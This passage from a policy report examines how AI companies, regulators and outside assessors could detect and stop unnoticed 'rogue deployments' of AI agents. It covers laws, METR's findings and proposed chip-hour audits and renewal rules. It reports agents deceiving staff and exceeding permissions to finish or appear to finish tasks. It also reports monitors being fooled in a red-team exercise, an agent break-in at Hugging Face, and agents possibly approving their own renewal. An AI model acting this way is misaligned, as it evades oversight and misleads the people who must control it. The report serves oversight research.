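| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework; summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days | The summaries of internal-use risk |
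| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Registration with the state; a public safety framework; critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | The safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit, if it covers chip use |
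| EU AI Act, with these duties since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Technical documents to the Commission's AI Office on request; serious incidents to the same office without undue delay | The computing used to train each model |

California's law is the most explicit about internal use. Large developers must explain publicly how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state a summary of each assessment. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so an agent occupying a few servers unnoticed would fall far below the threshold.

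The rules on incidents have a similar gap. In California, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A forgotten agent would probably do neither. The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a system that nobody has noticed never starts the clock. (If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.)

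New York's shorter deadline doesn't solve this problem. The state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and fines will reach $1 million for a first violation. Registration will let officials know which company to contact, but it won't list that company's clusters or computing jobs.

Illinois has the most promising provision. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can ask for evidence instead of taking the company's word for it, as an official who receives a summary must. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, they will look at chip use only when the framework mentions it.

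The EU comes closest to asking companies how they use their computing power. Developers must document how much computing and energy they used to train each model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply. But a company could truthfully report 5 × 10^25 FLOP for one model without saying what the rest of its chips were used for. The AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so a model kept purely for internal use may fall outside these duties.

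None of the four laws seems to require a company to account for how it used all its chips. The revoked American executive order wouldn't have done so either, since it covered a cluster's computing capacity rather than how the cluster was used.

### Employees who notice something

An engineer may notice a job that nobody can explain long before a regulator hears about it. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing covered employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised them.

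However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who notices a strange workload is more likely to maintain the cluster or pay its bills. California's general whistleblower law protects a much wider range of employees when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But having chips that nobody can account for doesn't breach SB 53, so an engineer who reported only that might have weak protection under either law.

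The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They have the same limitation, because the act doesn't require companies to explain every computing job.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The best public evidence about rogue deployments comes from the nonprofit METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

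Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what private information could be published, and then wrote a public report about all four.

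METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but varied in quality.

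METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

This is reassuring about large rogue deployments if the company is looking for them. Nobody investigates a system they haven't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to act even on agents that its staff had seen misbehaving. METR's conclusion was also about what agents could do, and did not come from searching four companies' clusters for rogue deployments already running.

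METR staff have separately tested the software that companies use to monitor their agents. One researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model would usually have to do that planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

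In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses. Some internal training had no monitoring when the exercise began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that the company has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

### How far to trust a voluntary assessment

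METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of its report. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the exercise without the public finding out. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started and dropped out. A company with embarrassing results would have had the strongest reason to leave.

The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It did all this partly to preserve good relationships with them. One reader of METR's summary said that METR needs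 those relationships more than the companies need METR.

In return, METR could publish its industry-wide report without a company veto, a right that earlier evaluators had often lacked. The companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies are unlikely to have wanted to invent the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. The omissions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know which company has the worst controls.

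The finding is also getting old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second report seems to have appeared by early December. METR has since focused on longer assessments of individual companies.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, leading AI companies promised to let outside assessors work inside them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

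Anthropic was the first to start embedding outside assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

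The terms differ a good deal. The table compares three of the arrangements, drawing on EconoTimes's report of Anthropic's terms, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
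| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two public reports | A public report, but with no results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Within set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
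| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets its staff study a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish what they find about it. They will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see it. Transluce doesn't describe its access as "employee-like", and it can publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

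Apollo Research's work is more relevant to the problem of unnoticed systems because its team will examine whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. But the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and argues that OpenAI has chosen good assessors but hasn't kept Altman's promise.

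Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seem to have real permission to talk to OpenAI's employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

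OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for assessments like these and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which is reasonable for a pilot, but casual conversation is one of the more likely ways to learn about an unexplained job. An assessor who could read OpenAI's internal messages might have told the leaders handling July's outage about the agents' message board.

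The other two pilots are with METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably to test its monitoring again later. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. A small agent running elsewhere in the company could easily fall outside all four pilots.

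### What the first results show about redaction

METR has published one assessment based on deep access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data including training compute. They wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to find out what every chip was doing.

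METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of the important evidence, including evidence it couldn't discuss.

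METR could also disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. Deeper access gives an assessor more evidence and the company more to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how useful an assessment was.

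OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they become public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security weakness that someone could exploit, but less sense for a report that the company can't explain some of its computing, as long as that report leaves out technical details.

Anthropic compares its assessors to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but the law puts bank examiners there, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence. Until governments provide that support, the companies decide which assessors to admit and what they can see.

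### Matching chip-hours to projects

An assessor inside a company could check whether it can explain what all its chips did, much as an accountant reconciles a company's books with its bank statement. This is a more basic check than testing the company's models. No AI company, assessor or regulator seems to have published such an audit or proposed one in this form, so the following is an illustration. The nearest proposal is the treaty inspector's calculation of whether there is enough spare computing for a large training run.

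The audit would have five steps:

1. Count the chips, using purchase records, leases and an inspection of the buildings.
2. Multiply by the hours in the period to get the chip-hours available.
3. Subtract the hours when chips were idle or broken, using the chips' own activity records.
4. Match every remaining job in the log of the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) to a project that someone approved.
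5. Investigate whatever is left.

As a formula:

unexplained chip-hours = available − idle or broken − matched to approved projects

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours. The company can explain 99% of them, in these invented proportions:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved training and research | 36,000,000 | 50% |
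| Answering outside customers | 25,200,000 | 35% |
| Staff and approved internal agents using finished models | 5,040,000 | 7% |
| Idle or broken | 5,040,000 | 7% |
| Unexplained | 720,000 | 1% |

The unexplained 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month. At October's index price for H100s, renting them would cost about $2 million. These chips could do only about 1% of the computing in a 10^26 FLOP training run, but they would fill 125 eight-chip servers, enough for ten rogue systems of twelve servers each.

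Most of the remainder would probably have an ordinary explanation, such as crashed jobs, unsynchronised clocks or mistyped project codes. But if staff explained 90% of it, the last 10% would still equal 100 chips, enough for one of those systems. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept an unexplained remainder just because it is a small percentage.

The job log makes this audit much more sensitive than a power meter would. One eight-chip server uses 5,760 chip-hours in 30 days, only 0.008% of the total, but it could still appear in the log as a single line with no project beside it. If the log listed the server as idle while its chips were busy, that would be even more suspicious.

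Inference is harder to reconcile because one chip may process requests from thousands of users at once. If a rogue agent's requests ran on chips that also served paying customers, the scheduler's records would correctly list those chips as serving customers, without revealing the agent. The auditor would also need records that match each request to the account that made it, and each internal account to a person or project.

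Jobs can also be mislabelled. If 1 job in 1,000 were, an auditor who picked 2,300 at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one mislabelled job (0.999^2,300 ≈ 0.1). Asking the people in charge of those jobs to explain them, at five minutes each, would take about 190 hours, which is manageable for a company with 100,000 chips. These interviews would catch a mistaken project code more reliably than a job that its owner misunderstood. The chip-hours behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, belonged to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had approved.

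The company could approve a project and its budget once, then let the team start as many jobs as it liked within that budget, so that researchers would not have to wait for approval of every experiment. Large companies presumably track much of this already, since their teams compete for chips. An outside auditor would mainly add an independent count and a reason to pursue the small discrepancies that a finance department would write off.

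A more general objection to auditing AI companies comes from Cotra (2026), who worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about verification too soon, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers haven't settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a much weaker one to counting chip-hours, because whether a job belongs to an approved project is an ordinary factual question.

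Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle, since Anthropic names compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. But an assessor could publish only the share of chip-hours that a company couldn't account for. Readers would learn that this share was 0.4%, say, without learning whether the company had 100,000 chips or a million.

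## Requiring a responsible person for every running system

An audit of chip-hours finds unexplained jobs only after they have run. A company or compute provider could instead let a system keep running only if a named person regularly confirms that they know about it and still want it. If nobody confirms, the system would stop, even if someone is still paying the bill.

Requiring a responsible person for every running system reverses the usual default, under which a system keeps running while its bills are paid until someone decides to stop it. The rule has five parts: an owner recorded at launch, an expiry date, periodic renewal, a spending limit, and an identifier that ties the system to a person or organisation. Software companies already offer versions of all five, but most are optional, and no law seems to require renewal.

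### An owner on record

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives AI agents accounts in a company's systems. Microsoft requires every new agent identity to have at least one "sponsor", who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent. A technical "owner", who manages the agent's credentials and settings, is optional.

A sponsor is close to a responsible person as defined here. But a sponsor can also be a group, whose members all have the same rights, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors. People easily neglect a duty they share with many others, so a company would do better to name one person and a deputy.

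Sponsors also change jobs. When a sponsor leaves, the software passes their agents to their manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This keeps a name on the record, but the manager may never have heard of the agents. A better rule would give the manager, say, two weeks to find out and confirm what each agent does.

A register also covers only the systems that someone registers. To catch the rest, the company's scheduler or the compute provider would have to refuse any job submitted without a responsible person's name. A rogue deployment could still use a real employee's name, so the software should notify employees whenever a job starts under their name.

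### Expiry dates and renewal

Suppose a company has 10,000 running systems and must confirm each one every 90 days. That is about 111 confirmations a day, which at five minutes each take a little over nine hours of staff time. If 500 people share the work, each confirms one system every four or five days.

The company would spend about 3,400 hours a year on this. At $100 an hour, that is $34 per system, compared with $8,800 a year to run even the cheap model at a dollar an hour.

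The bigger problem is people who approve renewals without reading them. Suppose a system becomes forgotten at a random point in its renewal period of T days, and reviewers wrongly renew a share m of forgotten systems each time. On average, a forgotten system will keep running for:

T ÷ 2 + T × m ÷ (1 − m) days

The T ÷ 2 is the average wait until the next renewal, and the rest is the time that careless renewals add.

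| Renewal period | Confirmations per day for 10,000 systems | Average extra running time if reviewers miss none | If they miss half | If they miss 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 333 | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |
| 90 days | 111 | 45 days | 135 days | 2.3 years |
| 365 days | 27 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 9.5 years |

A 90-day renewal that people read is therefore much better than a monthly one that they approve without reading. The last column treats each review as an independent chance to notice the problem. This may even be optimistic, because someone who has approved a system three times without looking will probably do it again.

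The renewal form could include a question that staff can answer only by checking the system, such as who used its output last month. The company could also include a few retired systems in the requests and count how many its staff renew, to estimate m.

Microsoft has only recently started to automate renewal. When a customer asked about it in May 2026 on an event page posted by Perina (2026), a Microsoft employee replied that companies could require periodic reviews but had to handle them manually. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, now lists a preview of policies with periodic reconfirmation, a minimum number of sponsors and grace periods.

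Another preview policy warns owners when their agents have been inactive for 60 days, disables the agents after 90 days and deletes them after 455. This should clear out dormant accounts, but not forgotten agents that are still running.

### What a spending limit stops

Providers improved their spending limits a good deal in 2026, after many customers received surprise bills. Google introduced monthly caps for its Gemini models in March, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). The software company Torii reports that OpenAI restored hard caps in July after removing them earlier in the year. Google extended caps to several cloud services the same month. Nambi (2026) promises in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services will take effect within minutes.

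According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the block lifts automatically at the start of the next month, although Nambi describes it as staying in place until someone lifts it. The automatic restart makes the cap a poor substitute for renewal. The average agent in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model test used $400 of inference in three days. At that rate, an agent with a $1,000 monthly cap on inference would run for about a week, pause, and start again on the first of the next month. It could spend $12,000 a year without anyone confirming that they wanted it. A model costing a dollar an hour would never reach the cap, because it would cost only about $730 a month.

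Google's cap applies to one service in one project, isn't available to resellers' accounts, and leaves rented machines running. AWS is offering some customers a stricter limit, which stops everything in a project until someone raises it. Someone then has to decide whether the project continues, but that person may not know what it does. Each provider sees only its own charges, so no single cap covers an agent that uses several providers.

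### Identifiers that lead to a human

Outsiders can use a company's records of who owns each agent only if they can connect an agent's behaviour to a record. Hugging Face couldn't make that connection when OpenAI's agents broke in.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses the term "thin identity" for a link between an AI system's actions and the humans behind it. In one of its examples, network logs show an intruder calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". The logs don't show who gave the agent its task or whether the name is true. The paper also warns that people will generally prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace to them, so voluntary labels will often be missing when investigators need them.

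*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifiers that software generates cryptographically, so each is unique without a central registry. Somebody still has to link each identifier to a verified person or company to show who is responsible, as a provider does when it checks a customer's identity at sign-up.

Copying is another difficulty. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that many copies of a model can run at once, and that nobody can guarantee one identifier per copy without tying it to particular hardware. A credential also can't guarantee what an agent will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that it was too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

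### What is habit, proposal or law

| Part | Available to companies now | Proposed | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner recorded at launch | Yes; Microsoft makes a sponsor compulsory in its own system | For all systems, by any provider | Human oversight of some high-risk systems in the EU and South Korea |
| Expiry and renewal | In preview at Microsoft | Chips that stop unless someone renews their permission | Apparently nowhere |
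| Spending limit | Yes, from several providers | A limit that only a named person can reset | Apparently nowhere |
| Identifier | Yes, within one organisation's systems | Identifiers that work everywhere | No US federal law |
| Power to stop a system | Yes, for the customer, and for the provider where its terms allow | Emergency orders to compute providers | In a few countries, for some systems |

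*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt machines and AI systems, describes the proposals behind the chips in the table. A chip would work only while its manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing its permission. As with renewal by a named person, the default is to stop unless someone renews. Renewing the chip's permission is much less precise, though, because a valid permission wouldn't show that anyone knew about the job running on the chip.

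### Stopping a hospital's system by mistake

An automatic stop can cause harm. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to pick out urgent scans overnight, and the system's sponsor misses the renewal deadline while on holiday. Turning the system off at 2 a.m. could delay someone's treatment. AWS designed its spending limit mainly for experiments and advises using it on live services only when a brief pause is acceptable.

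For most systems, a few reminders and a grace period should be enough. If responsibility for a safety-critical system lapses, the lapse should trigger a call to someone on duty, and the system should keep running until that person has moved its work to a backup. A hospital running such a system would have to register it as critical at launch and show that the backup works. Otherwise, every team would have an incentive to call its system critical.

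*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to stop. The hospital's backup should therefore be a different system, or staff who can sort the scans, rather than another copy of the same agent.

Companies also need a quick way to undo a mistaken stop. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) notes that in Microsoft's system, a sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on. Owners are optional, so an agent without one will stay off until an administrator re-enables it.

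### When nobody claims a system

A provider or a company's own staff may find a running system that nobody confirms is theirs. If the system isn't doing any visible harm, the order below is a suggestion for how to respond.

| Step | What happens | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the customer | The provider contacts the account's named people and sets a deadline | The provider |
| Check records | Staff look for the person who launched the system, its project and its recent activity | The customer; the provider for its own records |
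| Limit | Staff block new machines, extra spending and unnecessary outside connections | The customer; the provider if its terms allow it |
| Preserve evidence | Staff copy the disks, logs, instructions and any custom model weights | The customer; the provider if its terms or a legal order allow it |
| Suspend | Staff stop the program and cancel its passwords and keys | The customer; the provider if its terms allow it; in some countries, a public authority |
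| Notify | Staff tell affected users, other providers and, where the law requires it, a regulator | The customer or provider |

If the system is attacking someone, the provider should isolate the machines at once, without waiting for the customer to answer emails. It should save what evidence it can and make the calls afterwards.

A system is easier to limit if it has its own account. InfoQ recommends a separate account for every agent workload, because the company running it can then block expensive machines or unused models for that agent without affecting anything else.

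Investigators have to collect evidence before a system is suspended, because stopping the system can destroy the evidence. Perez notes that cutting the power may corrupt the logs. One of AWS's optional cost controls copies a server's disks before terminating it, but can also delete a customer's custom model weights. If a project reaches its spending limit and nobody acts for 90 days, AWS deletes its data, so an investigator who arrives in the fourth month might find nothing.

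Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out a similar sequence for disasters: contain the AI system, eliminate the threat, then recover. The framework is for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly, and its most drastic measures include shutting down power grids. One unclaimed agent on a rented server is far less serious, but two of the framework's ideas are useful here.

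Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents, and escalating measures authorised by people for an AI system that deliberately resists control. An expiry date is a simple circuit-breaker. Staff who find an unclaimed system usually won't know which kind of problem they have, so they have good reason to limit the system before investigating at length.

Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting restrictions before eliminating the threat, because the incident could start again. For an unclaimed agent, that means finding any copies and scheduled restarts before turning its server back on.

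### Who may order a stop

A customer can normally stop its own systems for any reason, but whether a provider can stop them depends largely on its contract with the customer. CoreWeave, for example, may suspend the account of a customer that doesn't pay.

If an unclaimed system's bill is paid and it hasn't harmed anyone, the provider may have no grounds to suspend it, and doing so could break the contract. Providers could fix this with a clause that requires a named contact for every system and allows suspension if nobody answers within a stated notice period.

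Governments have few powers to stop AI systems. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding rules about stopping a system or service. None of those in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on.

The powers that do exist depend on danger or a breach of the rules:

- Under the EU AI Act, a deployer (the organisation using the system) must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can order some systems off the market, and the Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model.
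- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies.
- In Vietnam, the authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report serious incidents but don't let the states stop a system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The company would have to save the model weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

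The bill would apply only to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. None of these powers can be used on a system merely because nobody can say whose it is.

Perez also studied 1,213 reported cases of AI harm, from deepfakes to robotaxi accidents. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle but someone lacked the means or the authority, and in 506 of these they mainly lacked legal authority. Among autonomous systems, however, the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in only 5. Only 6 of the 30 involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about the systems discussed here. Two language models did most of the classification, and Perez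 cautions that the split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on how they classified deepfakes and similar content.

### Agents spread across companies and countries

One company may host an agent's program while another runs its model and several more provide its email, payments and data. If the host turns off the program, any other copy of the program can still use the model. If the model's provider cuts off access, the program may continue to carry out instructions it has already received. Neither action recalls emails already sent or reverses payments already made. Perez found no law that provides for stopping an agent in several places at once.

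Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers voluntarily worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. But one participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers to agree in writing on technical help with compliance, but not on what to do in a shutdown. An order from one country may also have no force over a host in another, which is why Heim and colleagues argue that oversight through compute providers needs international adoption. Until then, large providers could at least keep an emergency contact list and agree on what information a request to suspend a system must contain.

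### Objections to mandatory renewal

The workload looks small for 10,000 systems, but some companies may have far more. Microsoft expects customers to have thousands or perhaps millions of agents and concludes that manual oversight won't be possible. A million agents on a 90-day cycle would need about 11,000 confirmations a day, which would take more than 900 hours of work. A company with that many agents would have to renew them by project rather than one by one. It could exempt agents set to end within a day, since they can't persist for months. The exemption would have to exclude agents that restart themselves or launch others.

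Renewing agents in groups saves time, but a person approving 5,000 at once knows less about each one. Letting a group lapse by mistake also does more damage than letting a single agent lapse. Entra Diff notes that disabling a template shared between organisations can break agents at other organisations too.

Some people will see mandatory renewal as surveillance of legitimate automation. A central register of every automated task would reveal a lot about businesses and could expose journalists or activists to a hostile government. The customer should therefore keep the detailed records and give the provider only a contact and a renewal date. Someone running a small program on a personal account could confirm it with one click.

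Better records can also prevent an unnecessarily broad shutdown. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. Collecting every user's nationality in advance would make such orders easier to carry out, but it would be a heavy demand. Knowing who is responsible for each agent is a much more modest one.

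The strongest objection to this requirement is that people can give false confirmations, though if someone lies about a system they understand, investigators at least know whom to question. An agent might also try to approve its own renewal. Microsoft allows software accounts to be owners and can give agents their own user accounts, so a renewal system would have to check that a human was approving the request.

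Renewal offers much less protection when the person confirming is honestly mistaken. OpenAI's staff, for example, would probably have renewed the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The renewal form should therefore include evidence from sources other than the agent, such as the bill and the provider's list of outside machines the agent contacted.
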